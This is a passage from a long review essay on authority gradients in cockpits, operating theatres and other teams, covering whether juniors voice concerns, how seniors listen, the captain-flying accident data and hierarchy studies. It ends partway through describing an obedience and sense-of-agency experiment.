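One of the eight accidents was the crash of a United Airlines DC-8 at Portland, Oregon, in 1978. The crew became absorbed in a landing gear problem and ran out of fuel. When the captain asked for figures that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air, the flight engineer replied, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The engineer stated the fuel problem clearly but left the captain to work out that they should land now.

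The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu described cockpit errors to airline pilots and asked what they would say to the colleague making them. Captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to choose suggestions and hints. Pilots of both ranks thought the best wording fell between the two and appealed to the crew's shared task. For example, "We need to be at 7,000" states the problem and what to do about it without sounding like an order to a superior.

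### Warnings in 172 accidents

If steep authority gradients caused accidents mainly by silencing juniors, juniors should rarely raise concerns in accident recordings. To test this, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers. These came from 172 transcripts of accidents between 1962 and 2018 in which 11,001 people died. Research assistants marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard or concern, then read the next three turns to see whether the others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

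Crews raised a concern in all but two of the accidents. In one of the two, a bomb destroyed Air India 182, so the crew may have had nothing to warn about. On average, speakers raised a concern in 14% of the turns in a transcript.

The count behind this finding includes captains' own concerns, so it does not show that a junior warned a senior in nearly every accident. It also includes warnings that came too late to help. Noort and colleagues illustrate the most favourable kind of response with an exchange from the Portland flight, in which the first officer says they cannot reach any airport and the captain immediately orders a distress call. By then the engines were failing. In another accident, a co-pilot remarked on "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react in time and 24 people died. Judging by the transcripts, complete silence is unlikely to explain most accidents,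 but juniors may still have waited too long to speak up.

Noort and colleagues had no transcripts from normal flights or near misses, which airlines keep confidential. Their sample therefore leaves out flights that a warning saved, and it cannot show how often warnings work. But crews stayed completely silent in only 2 of the 172 accidents. If a dangerous situation were ten times as likely to end in an accident when nobody said anything, this would mean that crews stayed completely silent in only about one dangerous situation in 850. Complete silence must be either rare or much less dangerous than the tenfold figure assumes.

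Alkov's study of Navy and Marine aircraft mishaps, in the volume by Adams and Adams, tested Edwards's idea on the same kind of evidence. Military rank makes the gap between two pilots easy to measure, but mishap crews have to be compared with all crews. If a third of mishap crews had a large gap in rank, that would be alarming if only a tenth of all crews had one, but not if a third did.

### What the others did with the warning

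Noort and colleagues conclude that a lack of listening is a bigger problem than a lack of warnings. Some of their cases fit this well. Before one cargo aircraft stalled, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a light on the ground to guide the landing. On another flight, a first officer complained, "I hate the altitude jumping around," and the captain, who was trying to see the ground, did not respond. Both captains were concentrating on something else, so it is hard to tell whether rank had any effect.

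The overall figures are less clear than the individual cases. Crews responded well to most concerns. They responded well to every concern in 82 accidents and repeatedly responded badly in 33, so poor listening cannot explain most of the accidents. Crews that responded badly raised fewer concerns, but differences in how crews responded accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the number raised.

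Noort and colleagues also report that juniors got worse responses than captains, and that listening improved after crew resource management began. The statistics for both results are inconsistent. With the stated degrees of freedom, the F values of 1.345 and 1.685 would give p-values of about .25 and .20, whereas the paper reports .002 and below .001. The degrees of freedom may be misprints, but neither result deserves much weight until somebody rechecks it.

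Deciding what counts as listening is part of the difficulty. Noort and colleagues score a spoken agreement as favourable, even if no action follows. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, looked more closely at 45 transcripts, this time from near misses as well as crashes. They count listening as effective when people act on a warning or try to work out what it means, and as ineffective when people dismiss it or respond only for form's sake, as when a captain says "okay" and carries on descending.

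Their explanation is that engaging with a warning gives the whole crew a shared and accurate picture of the danger. This fits the altitude example, where the crew will discover the error if the captain replies, "I heard six, let's check," even though the captain disagreed at first. So a captain can listen well without giving way to the junior or giving up final authority.

The 45 transcripts were used to develop this account, so they can't also be used to test it. In a doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) went on to analyse 412 incidents. Good listening helped crews recover their understanding of the situation after they had lost it, and incidents in which they recovered it were less severe. Because the incidents varied in severity, they provide better evidence than accidents alone could. But the causation could partly run the other way, since a mild problem leaves a crew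 more time to listen and think.

The coding method that Pandolfo used also works on live conversation, according to *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*. An airline could therefore use it in simulator sessions to measure how captains respond when crew members speak up, without waiting for an accident.

### National culture and crew training

Noort and colleagues also examined power distance, the degree to which people accept inequalities of power as legitimate. They gave each crew the psychologist Geert Hofstede's power distance score for the country where its airline was registered. When the score was 50 points higher, about half the scale, the odds that a junior's turn raised a concern were a third lower, while the odds for a captain's turn were about a third higher. These effects largely cancelled out when the two ranks were combined.

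Juniors in countries with high power distance did not receive worse responses when they spoke up (r = −0.04). In these accidents, a culture of deference seems to have had more effect on whether juniors spoke than on whether captains listened. However, a country's score is weak evidence of the gradient between two particular pilots. The researchers did not know the pilots' nationalities, and many airlines employ foreign crews.

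In the same data, the proportion of speaking turns that raised a concern fell after crew resource management training began in the early 1980s, although Noort and colleagues had expected crews to raise more concerns. The fall was especially large in countries with low power distance.

The training did not necessarily silence people. If captains act on the first warning, juniors don't need to repeat it. Training may also have prevented many of the accidents that a warning could prevent, so the sample was left with those in which speaking up was of little use. Over the same decades, airlines also phased out flight engineers, which removed one of the two juniors from many cockpits. Accident transcripts can't separate these explanations.

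Other evidence about the training concerns accidents overall rather than speaking up. In a paper reprinted by Adams and Adams, Alan Diehl of the US Air Force Safety Agency reviewed twelve evaluations of training in crew management and decision-making, and concluded that such training might cut accidents caused by crew error by as much as 81%. That is the most favourable figure, and Diehl was not neutral, having drafted the first official recommendation that US airlines adopt the training after investigating the Portland crash. Diehl also acknowledged that accidents are too rare to be a good measure of success. Even if the 81% were right, it could not be credited to challenging captains alone, because the courses also taught crews other skills, such as managing attention, stress and risk.

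### Planted errors in the operating theatre

In 2004, the emergency physicians Karen Cosby and Pat Croskerry argued that authority gradients contribute to errors in medicine much as they do in aviation. Medical training depends on supervision, so juniors routinely work under the people who assess them. Their evidence was one patient's story and a series of examples, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In simulations, researchers can have a senior make the same mistake in front of many juniors and count how many object.

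*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) reports the largest effect, from a trial with 55 medical students. Each student learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon told some students that their opinion was important and told others, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon instructed them all to cut without burning. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%).

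With so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be large. The surgeon had the same rank in both groups, so a few sentences were enough to change the effect of the gradient. However, students who have just learned a procedure depend unusually heavily on the surgeon's cues, and few surgeons are as blunt as the discouraging script.

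A similar change had a less clear effect on trainee anaesthetists. In *Power and conflict* (2015), 34 of them faced a simulated airway emergency with a consultant who was either strict or inclusive. The consultant made clearly wrong decisions that gave each trainee four chances to object, and researchers scored how well the trainees challenged them. The median best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the inclusive one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but trainees challenged poorly even with the inclusive consultant.

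In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), the researchers had a supervisor order a blood transfusion for a patient who had explicitly refused one on religious grounds. Most of the anaesthesia trainees complied, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up a non-hierarchical team.

*Potential confounder in the ethical dilemma of challenging authority* (2013), a letter to the journal, raised a problem with using this scenario to study authority. A trainee might go along with the transfusion because they are reluctant to let a patient die, and would then have done so whatever the supervisor's rank. Cutting without burning is a better test in this respect because the students had no reason of their own to do it.

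### Training people to object

Other trials trained the person who was supposed to object rather than the senior. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, 35 practising anaesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and 36 took it afterwards. The simulation included problems with a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist, and the workshop made no significant difference to how participants handled any of them.

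Afterwards, the obstacles to speaking up that participants mentioned most often were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes about others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and fear of repercussions. Assertiveness training addresses only some of these. Someone who isn't sure there is a problem needs a quick way to find out, such as a second opinion, which participants said also helped them speak up.

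*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) reports a more successful trial. One group of anaesthesia residents learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor, and another received general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. Residents may learn such techniques more readily than established specialists, whose habits are set, or the content of the teaching may have mattered more than the audience, but the two trials differ in too many ways to tell. The second trial also suggests that general teamwork training, which crew resource management resembles, may not be enough to teach people to object.

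### When the patient is awake

Most medical training favours direct challenges, partly because aviation does. But unlike airline passengers, who can't hear the cockpit, a woman in labour can hear what staff say to each other. Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) found in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* that the main reason people gave for challenging a senior indirectly or not at all was that the patient could hear them.

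Researchers ran a simulated birth 13 times with 39 staff at a Canadian hospital. In each run, the senior obstetrician secretly followed a script with five lapses, such as asking for a drug that was unsafe for the patient and leaving in the middle of a crisis. Staff very rarely challenged the obstetrician directly. In interviews afterwards, they said that open disagreement would damage the patient's trust in the team. Some also feared consequences for themselves, and one resident worried that a senior doctor "would hate me the whole time".

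Staff had gentler methods. They asked the senior to demonstrate something, presented an objection as a request for teaching, or stated a fact, such as how long the baby's heart rate had been low. One obstetrician described arriving to find that a nurse had already prepared the paperwork for a caesarean. *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) reports a similar approach in interviews with 18 surgical trainees, most of whom voiced their concerns as questions.

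The senior obstetricians said that they preferred these hints to a direct challenge in front of a patient, but they often recognised them as challenges only during the discussion afterwards. Some admitted that a tired or distracted doctor could miss them. The study did not measure whether direct or indirect challenges prevented more errors. Goguen and colleagues' finding about softened proposals also suggests that hints can go unheeded.

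A statement of fact followed by a proposed action might satisfy both needs. "The heart rate has been 60 for three minutes. Shall we move to theatre?" doesn't accuse anyone of a mistake, and the senior can hardly take it for small talk. The pilots in Fischer and Orasanu's research preferred similar wording.

### Handing the problem upwards

For *Facing hierarchy* (2022), Garber, Posner and colleagues interviewed eight obstetrics residents after a simulation in which their supervisor refused to perform an urgent caesarean. Some had pressed for the operation and looked for allies among the nurses, while others had reported the baby's heart rate and considered their duty done. One explained that the supervisor was the most responsible physician, and so was "taking that responsibility on" by deciding to wait.

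The volunteer's dilemma predicts this effect for the helper when everyone knows who is in charge. The residents noticed the danger and mentioned it, then said no more because the supervisor was responsible. Naming a responsible person can therefore weaken a warning even when the junior isn't afraid of anyone. A hospital could give the junior a separate duty, such as calling a second consultant if a serious concern remains unresolved.

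A fellow resident, whom the participants knew, played the supervisor, yet they still felt the hierarchy strongly. Evidently, occupying the role can be enough to create a gradient, even without years of seniority. The interviews covered only eight residents, though, so they can show that this reasoning occurs but not how often.

### Training juniors or changing seniors

A warning prevents an error only if all four steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose first officers notice 90% of a captain's errors, mention 80% of those they notice and state 80% of their warnings clearly. If captains act on 60% of the clear warnings, the crew corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 35%, of the captain's errors.

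| Change | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| First officers mention every error they notice | 43% |
| Captains act on 90% of clear warnings | 52% |
| Captains act on 90%, and first officers mention 90% as a result | 58% |

The figures are invented, and different ones could change the ranking. If captains already acted on nearly every clear warning, training first officers would achieve more. But the calculation shows why it isn't enough for first officers to always speak up clearly if captains don't respond. It also shows why a change in the captain's behaviour can both lead the captain to act on more warnings and encourage first officers to give more of them. The trial with medical students is evidence for the second effect, since the surgeon's manner changed how many of them spoke.

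The trials don't show whether it is better to change the senior's manner or to train the people who are supposed to object. Changing the senior's manner had a large effect on students and an uncertain one on trainee anaesthetists. Training worked for residents but not for practising specialists. None of these trials compared the two approaches directly, and none measured whether a real senior, rather than an actor with a script, would have accepted the correction.

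Senior staff may also not know that they need to change. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022) report that many of the obstetricians whose scripted errors went unchallenged in the Canadian simulation had expected somebody to object. They had thought of themselves as approachable because they weren't rude. One complained that nobody had "questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing".

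Pack and colleagues concluded from the interviews that seniors have to actively invite correction. They can do this by being present on the ward, thinking aloud when they are unsure, and discussing difficult cases with the team afterwards. Besides easing juniors' nerves, thinking aloud should make mistakes easier to challenge. A captain who says, "I'm setting 6,000, because I heard six," gives the first officer a specific claim to check and an easy moment to disagree, while keeping the authority to decide.

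## Separating command from hands-on control

A captain who thinks aloud while flying is easier to correct. An airline could also have the first officer fly while the captain watches for errors, so that the first officer would less often have to correct a superior's flying.

Many commanders in other fields already leave the controls to someone else. *Command and Control* (Beveridge, Henderson and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on how airline crews divide their roles, describes these crews as unusual because the leader regularly operates the controls. *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that the review contrasts them with ship captains and military commanders, and cites a finding from nuclear power that supervisors needed to step back from operating the plant to keep track of its condition.

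### What flying does to a captain's judgement

Flying an aircraft takes attention that a captain could otherwise use to make decisions. In a NASA simulation, captains took longer to decide to shut down a malfunctioning engine when they were flying than when the first officer was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites this result in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990.

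A captain who is flying also has to overrule their own plan when it needs to change. Captains made 49 of the 51 poor tactical decisions that the NTSB identified in these accidents, 44 of them while flying. Their most common poor decision was to carry on when the situation called for a change, especially by continuing an approach when they should have abandoned the landing and climbed away (a go-around).

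First officers find such errors hard to challenge. A captain who continues a bad approach takes no new action, so no particular moment calls for an objection, and the first officer can always hope that the captain will go around in a few seconds. A wrong altitude on the dial is easier to challenge because it is visible and clearly wrong. Of the 51 poor decisions, 28 went unchallenged. The NTSB found failures to monitor or challenge a colleague in 31 of the 37 accidents, though it could not tell whether the silent pilot had missed the error or noticed it and said nothing.

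In a 2020 experiment by Behrend and Dehais, which Becker and Ayton describe, 62 airline pilots faced a simulated landing with a tailwind strong enough that company rules required them to go around, but only about half did. Captains and first officers who were flying did not differ significantly, but among those who were monitoring, captains were significantly more likely to start a go-around. This is good evidence that captains monitor more effectively than first officers, at least for this decision.

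Beveridge and colleagues found 18 relevant studies, of which 16 reported some effect of who was flying. They attributed the effects to the captain's workload, the first officer's lack of experience, and the difference in status between the two. The studies measured different things, including monitoring and decision-making, so the count does not mean that 16 studies found more accidents with the captain flying.

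### 841 accidents and incidents

Becker and Ayton looked for the effect in a commercial database of airline accidents and incidents around the world. They kept events from 2000 to 2020 in which either pilot could have been flying and the crew's actions might have mattered. They therefore left out most events on the ground, purely technical failures, collisions between aircraft, military flights and small aircraft. They could establish who was flying in 841 of the remaining 2,293 events. Those 841 events killed 5,318 people.

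| | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 163 | 41 | 80% |
| Serious incidents | 394 | 184 | 68% |
| Other incidents | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71% |
| Deaths | 4,079 | 1,239 | 77% |

If the two pilots fly equally often, each row should split roughly evenly. All the imbalances in events are statistically significant (p < .001 overall), and the imbalance is larger for destroyed aircraft than for serious incidents (p = .001). Becker and Ayton also report a significant difference in deaths, but their test treats each death as independent, although people in the same crash tend to die together. The number of fatal events is a sounder measure. The captain was flying in 72 of them and the first officer in 18. Fatal crashes with the captain flying killed no more people on average than the others, so the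 difference in deaths comes from the number of fatal crashes.

The captain's share of events was at least 65% in every region of the world that Becker and Ayton examined. It also rose over the period (Kendall's tau = 0.46, p = .003), although airlines had been teaching crew resource management for decades and the monitoring pilot had a new title. The fatal accident rate stayed low, so the rise does not mean that flying became more dangerous. The captain's share would also rise if airlines got better at preventing accidents with the first officer flying.

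### Whether captains just fly the difficult flights

All of this assumes that captains fly about half the time. Becker and Ayton tested the assumption with bird and wildlife strikes, which should be equally likely whoever is flying. In the 30 cases where they could identify the pilot, the captain was flying in 14 and the first officer in 16. The check is clever but weak, because if captains flew 60% of the time, a sample of 30 would still include 14 or fewer captains about one time in ten. It also provides little evidence about flights in bad weather, which captains may keep for themselves.

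Takeovers cause a bigger problem. When a first officer bounced a landing and the captain took the controls and crashed, Becker and Ayton counted the captain as flying. They did the same in the 55 events where both pilots were using their controls at once. In 22 of those, the pilots were pushing in opposite directions. Becker and Ayton acknowledge the problem and show that the imbalance remains, though a good deal smaller, if the first officer is counted as flying in every event where the captain took over or both pilots were on the controls.

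| How the events are counted | Captain | First officer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By who was flying when it mattered | 597 | 244 | 2.4 |
| By who was flying originally | 506 | 335 | 1.5 |
| With all those disputed events counted as the first officer's | 490 | 351 | 1.4 |

The middle row is the most useful for an airline deciding who should fly, because the airline can choose who starts the flight at the controls but cannot rule out takeovers. The row is derived from the numbers of takeovers that Becker and Ayton report. By this count, captains were flying in 60% of events instead of 71%. That is still much too far from an even split to be chance, but it is the share we would expect if captains actually flew 60% of the time.

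The captain was flying in 45 of the events that the crew could not have prevented, and the first officer in 26. Who was flying should make no difference to these events, and if captains and first officers flew equally often, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Most of these events involved a technical failure or an emergency, when captains are more likely to take over, so takeovers may explain much of the gap. This suggests that the overall figure of 71% also partly reflects when captains choose to fly.

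The pattern is more convincing for destroyed aircraft. When the crew could have prevented the loss, the captain was flying in 149 cases and the first officer in 30. When they could not, the captain was flying in 9 and the first officer in 10. We would expect this difference if having the captain fly makes crews worse at preventing crashes. However, there were few unpreventable losses, and Becker, an airline pilot, judged preventability himself where the investigators had not. An independent examiner agreed with his judgements in all 32 events they both assessed. For serious incidents, the captain was flying in about 68% of cases, whether or not the crew could have prevented them.

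Earlier research dealt with difficult flights more directly. The captain was flying in 30 of the NTSB's 37 accidents. The NTSB then excluded accidents in which the captain had taken over, the crew had made causal errors while taxiing (usually the captain's job), or weather had played a part. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If the captain and first officer were equally likely to be flying, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from the imbalance.

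It also considered whether the imbalance arose because many captains choose to fly when a crew first works together. Seven of the 16 accidents with the relevant records happened on the pilots' first flight together. But where the records also showed who was flying, most of the accidents with the captain flying were not on first flights, so this habit is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

In *Who Is Flying This Plane Anyway?*, Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues (1999) used voluntary reports from pilots. The captain was flying in 142 of 221 incidents involving an error (64%). Captains also lost situation awareness, an accurate understanding of what is happening, more often when flying than when monitoring. This was true across aircraft types, stages of flight and weather conditions, so difficult weather cannot be the whole explanation.

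Other studies found more mixed results or no effect. In *Flight crew performance when pilot-flying and pilot-not-flying duties are exchanged*, Orlady (1982) examined 245 incidents reported by pilots. Near collisions, take-off problems and failures to cross a point at the assigned altitude were more common when the captain was flying. Other altitude errors, landing incidents and near collisions during the approach were more common when the first officer was flying. Having the captain monitor may therefore prevent some errors but let others through, possibly including the wrong altitude on the dial.

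In 2012, Boss studied 50 major US accidents from 1991 to 2010 and found no association between accidents and which pilot was flying. If the pilot flying were known in every case, a study of this size would detect a true 71–29 split about four times in five, but a 60–40 split only about one time in four. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect in US airlines, but not against a moderate one.

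Together, the studies support a real effect, but probably a smaller one than the ratio of 2.4 suggests. None of the accident studies assigned roles at random, and investigators often don't report who was flying. Becker and Ayton want investigators to record this routinely, which would take little effort and make the next analysis much more reliable.

### Workload or status

The remedy depends on what causes the effect. If captains make worse decisions because flying absorbs their attention, they need to fly less at demanding moments, even if their first officers are assertive. If first officers fail to correct captains because of rank, a smaller difference in status might be enough.

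In the doctoral thesis *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, Becker (2024) looked for signs of status in the same 841 events. First officers averaged 34 years old when the captain was flying and 39 when they were flying themselves. In an analysis that considered several factors together, a younger first officer and a captain with more hours on the aircraft type were each associated with the captain flying. The national culture of the airline's home country made no detectable difference once Becker allowed for age and experience.

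This fits the idea that young first officers hesitate to correct experienced captains, or that captains ignore them. But the analysis used only 144 events, because many reports left out the pilots' ages or hours. Younger first officers may also miss more errors, or captains may be quicker to take the controls from them. Becker suggests another explanation, that captains may monitor an older first officer less effectively to avoid conflict.

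Becker and Ayton's figures on teamwork do not settle the question either. Crews showed poor teamwork in 88% of the events that could be judged. If having the captain fly damaged teamwork, captains should have been flying more often in those events than in the rest. They were in events where the aircraft was destroyed, but not in all events combined.

### The monitored approach

Some airlines have acted on the idea. In 1992, Stewart described a major European airline that had the first officer fly from the start of the descent to decision altitude, the height at which the crew must go around if they can't see enough to land. This left the captain free to monitor the descent. Pilots call this a monitored approach. In the usual version, the captain takes over and lands if the runway is in sight by that height, and otherwise the first officer goes around.

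This arrangement makes going around the default instead of landing. A captain who is flying an approach has to decide to abandon it, and captains often failed to do so in the accidents the NTSB reviewed. In a monitored approach, the first officer goes around unless the captain decides to land. The crew also plans the handover in advance, which should avoid the confusion of two pilots using the controls at once. Becker and Ayton give no accident figures for airlines that use the procedure, so the case for it rests on how it works.

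A 2004 report edited by Sexton advised captains to hand the controls to the first officer if the workload became high while they were flying. Left to themselves, captains usually do the opposite. In the events Becker and Ayton studied, crews announced 55 changes of control, and in 52 of them the captain took over from the first officer. Captains may distrust first officers' flying, or feel that the person responsible for the flight ought to be flying it. The rules that require captains to fly at certain airports may encourage that feeling.

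One objection is that first officers are too inexperienced to fly in demanding conditions. Beveridge replied in an interview with PsyPost that monitoring may take even more judgement than flying, so an airline that doubts its first officers' flying should not be comfortable relying on them to supervise a captain. The reply is fair and supports training first officers better in both roles, but it does not show that inexperienced pilots fly well enough.

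A monitoring captain also has to be willing to intervene. The pilots' association AOPA describes a crash after a clearly overloaded first officer flew a badly unstable approach in the dark. The NTSB listed the captain's failure to take over among the contributing factors. The captain had plenty of authority but let the approach continue, so having the senior pilot monitor does not guarantee good monitoring.

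If captains never flew, their skills would fade, and they would be less able to take over when it mattered. Becker and Ayton propose training both pilots as captains and putting the pilot monitoring in command. The two would swap roles after each flight, so both would keep practising both jobs. This would require more training, and pilots might hesitate to give orders to a colleague who will be in charge on the next flight. Airlines could study the idea without changing the law much, because European rules already let first officers practise command under a captain's supervision.

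### Leaders at a resuscitation

Emergency medicine, unlike aviation, has randomised trials of leadership. In a Swiss trial that Sabina Hunziker and colleagues published in 2010, 237 medical students in teams of three treated a simulated cardiac arrest. The researchers then taught some teams leadership and communication, and taught others the correct arm and shoulder position for chest compressions.

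Four months later, the teams treated another simulated arrest. In the first three minutes, those with leadership instruction gave chest compressions for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for those with technical instruction. They also started sooner, after 44 seconds rather than 67, and made more leadership statements. Leadership instruction therefore improved treatment as well as communication. However, 59% of the teams with technical instruction had the correct arm and shoulder position, compared with 23% of those with leadership instruction.

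The evidence that leaders should keep their hands free comes mainly from observation. The trial does not show this, because the researchers did not assign some leaders to stand back and others to join in. In 1999, Cooper and Wakelam reported on recordings of real resuscitation attempts. Leaders who joined in with the physical work were less likely to organise their teams well, and their teams carried out tasks less effectively. But a leader may join in because the team is short of people or already struggling, just as a captain may take the controls because a landing is going wrong.

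Training that improves leadership does not always improve patient care. In a 2020 trial by Rosemarie Fernandez and colleagues, trainee doctors received either four hours of simulation-based leadership training or a standard orientation, and then led the treatment of real trauma patients. The trained group scored much higher on leadership (11.3 against 7.2), but the quality of care was about the same (62 against 60, a difference easily explained by chance). Doctors who led better did tend to give better care, so the training may have had a benefit too small for the trial to detect. Experienced nurses and colleagues may also have done the right things without much direction, whereas the Swiss students had to organise themselves from scratch.

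Standing back also affects the rest of the team differently in each setting. In a team of three, a leader who does no physical work leaves only two people to share it, and chest compressions are tiring. An airliner needs only one pilot at the controls, so the captain can monitor without leaving the flying short-handed.

### When the autopilot is flying

When the autopilot is on, the pilot flying still chooses the altitude, speed and route, and the other pilot still has to check those choices. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt and colleagues therefore count failing to check the autopilot's settings and modes as a monitoring error.

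In Becker and Ayton's data, the captain's share of accidents rose over 21 years as automation took over more of the work. It should have fallen if the physical effort of flying were the main problem. This suggests that status, or a pilot's commitment to their own plan, matters more than handling the controls. The evidence is weak because much else changed over that period, and Becker and Ayton did not separate flights on autopilot from flights by hand. The NTSB's accidents cannot be used to test this, since none involved the highly automated aircraft of the time.

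Becker and Ayton also point out that airlines are inconsistent in guarding against errors, because they prepare for a quick correction of the autopilot but not of a human pilot. At critical moments on autopilot, the pilot flying must keep hands and feet loosely on the controls, ready to take over if the autopilot fails. When a pilot flies by hand, the monitoring pilot does not have to do the same.

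Having the captain monitor may achieve less when the autopilot is on than when the first officer flies by hand. Only one person can fly by hand, so the first officer does that while the captain watches. With the autopilot on, the first officer is mostly watching too, and the two pilots resemble the pairs in Berlin who shared the monitoring of one machine and checked less. Responsibilities would be clearer if the first officer made every change to the settings and the captain compared each one with the clearance before the aircraft responded. In the original altitude error, the captain would then look for 7,000 on the display, find 6,000, and have the authority to change it.

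## What a chain of command does to results and to felt responsibility

When the first officer changes the settings and the captain checks them, one person is in command of another's actions. Many organisations work this way. Researchers have asked whether it makes teams perform better, and whether the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out each feel that the result is their own doing.

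### Whether hierarchical teams do better

*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams. On average, more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (estimated correlation ρ = −.08) and were slightly less viable, meaning less able and willing to keep working together (ρ = −.11). If hierarchy and performance each follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.08 means that about 47% of teams in the more hierarchical half beat the median team, compared with about 53% in the less hierarchical half.

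The average can be this close to zero even if some hierarchies help and others do real harm. Greer and colleagues traced the harm to conditions that encourage conflict. Hierarchy did more damage in teams whose members had different skills, and in teams where people could rise or fall in rank. It did more good when the task was ambiguous, presumably because somebody had to decide what the team was trying to do. Hierarchy had also seemed to do more damage when membership kept changing, but that result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected the coding of one study.

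These results suggest that a chain of command harms a cockpit crew less than it harms most teams. The two pilots have similar skills, and the first officer cannot win command from the captain during a flight, so they have little reason to compete for it.

Greer and colleagues also expected hierarchy to help more when team members depend on one another's work, but found no support for this. Ronay, Greenaway and colleagues had reported this effect in *The Path to Glory is Paved with Hierarchy* (2012). They had 138 students write about a time when they had power over somebody, a time when somebody had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. The students then worked in groups of three to make sentences that each needed a word from every member. Groups with one student from each writing task averaged 4.5 sentences. Groups of three who had recalled having power averaged 2.5, and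 groups of three who had recalled lacking it averaged 3.1. When the groups listed new uses for a brick or a paperclip, which one person could do alone, their make-up had no significant effect.

The students had only written about power, so nobody in these groups had authority over the others. The experiment also had no groups in which all three students had written about the supermarket. It shows that mixed groups did better than groups in which everyone felt powerful or everyone felt powerless, but such neutral groups might have done just as well as the mixed ones. A second experiment, which sorted students by finger length as a rough sign of exposure to testosterone before birth, also lacked a neutral comparison group. Ronay and colleagues also cite studies of professional sport, in which large differences in pay went with worse results in baseball but better results in basketball, where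 players have to coordinate more closely.

*Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) examined 5,104 Himalayan expeditions involving 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures had more climbers reach the summit, but also had more climbers die. The pattern appeared in group expeditions but not among solo climbers, which suggests that it comes from how teams work and not just from national differences in skill or appetite for risk. Expert climbers surveyed for the study expected a hierarchical culture to improve coordination, but also to make people share less information and feel less safe speaking up.

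A simpler explanation is that members of hierarchical teams are reluctant to challenge the leader's plan, so the team is slow to turn back. Such a team will reach more summits and suffer more deaths, just as a captain who never aborts a landing will land on time more often and crash more often. This could account for both results without any improvement in coordination. Whichever explanation is right, an organisation that counted only summits, and not deaths, would conclude that hierarchy works.

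### Clear roles and steep status

Theorists who favour hierarchy argue that it reduces conflict by making clear who does what and who follows whom. Critics argue that it gives people at the top too much influence and keeps useful information from people at the bottom. The benefits come mainly from clear roles and the harms from steep differences in status, and a team can have either without the other.

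| | Small difference in status | Large difference in status |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear who decides** | Two captains, one of them designated pilot in command | The KLM captain and first officer at Tenerife |
| **Unclear who decides** | Two junior doctors who each assume the other will call for help | A consultant who joins a resuscitation without saying whether he or she is taking over |

Many studies measure only status or something close to it, such as pay gaps, feelings of power or a country's cultural values. None of these measures whether the members of a team knew who would make the decision. Greer and colleagues compared different forms of hierarchy, including acyclical ones, in which Carol cannot outrank Ann if Ann outranks Bob and Bob outranks Carol. This form is closest to a clear assignment of authority, but they had only one study of it after the correction. Their average result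 is therefore a weak reason to avoid steep differences in status, and hardly any reason to avoid naming who is in charge.

### Measuring the sense of agency

A hierarchy might also change how responsible people feel for what they do. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in 1961, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% went on to the maximum. In another version, where volunteers only assisted while somebody else operated the switch, 92.5% continued to the maximum. Milgram thought that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of another person's wishes and stop feeling responsible.

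Others have disputed this. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, found that many volunteers doubted that the shocks were real. Rates of obedience cannot show whether the volunteers felt less responsible, because someone can obey an order and still feel fully responsible.

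More recent experiments try to measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Researchers can ask about it, but people may report what they think they ought to feel. A less direct method uses an effect called intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, the gap seems shorter if they moved voluntarily than if, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger. Researchers ask people to estimate the gap and treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

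### Giving orders and following them

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used both methods with 35 women, who worked in groups of three and took turns in three roles. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a real, painful shock. A tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. In one condition, the agent chose freely and earned €0.05 for each shock, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided, the agent had to obey, and both earned the money.

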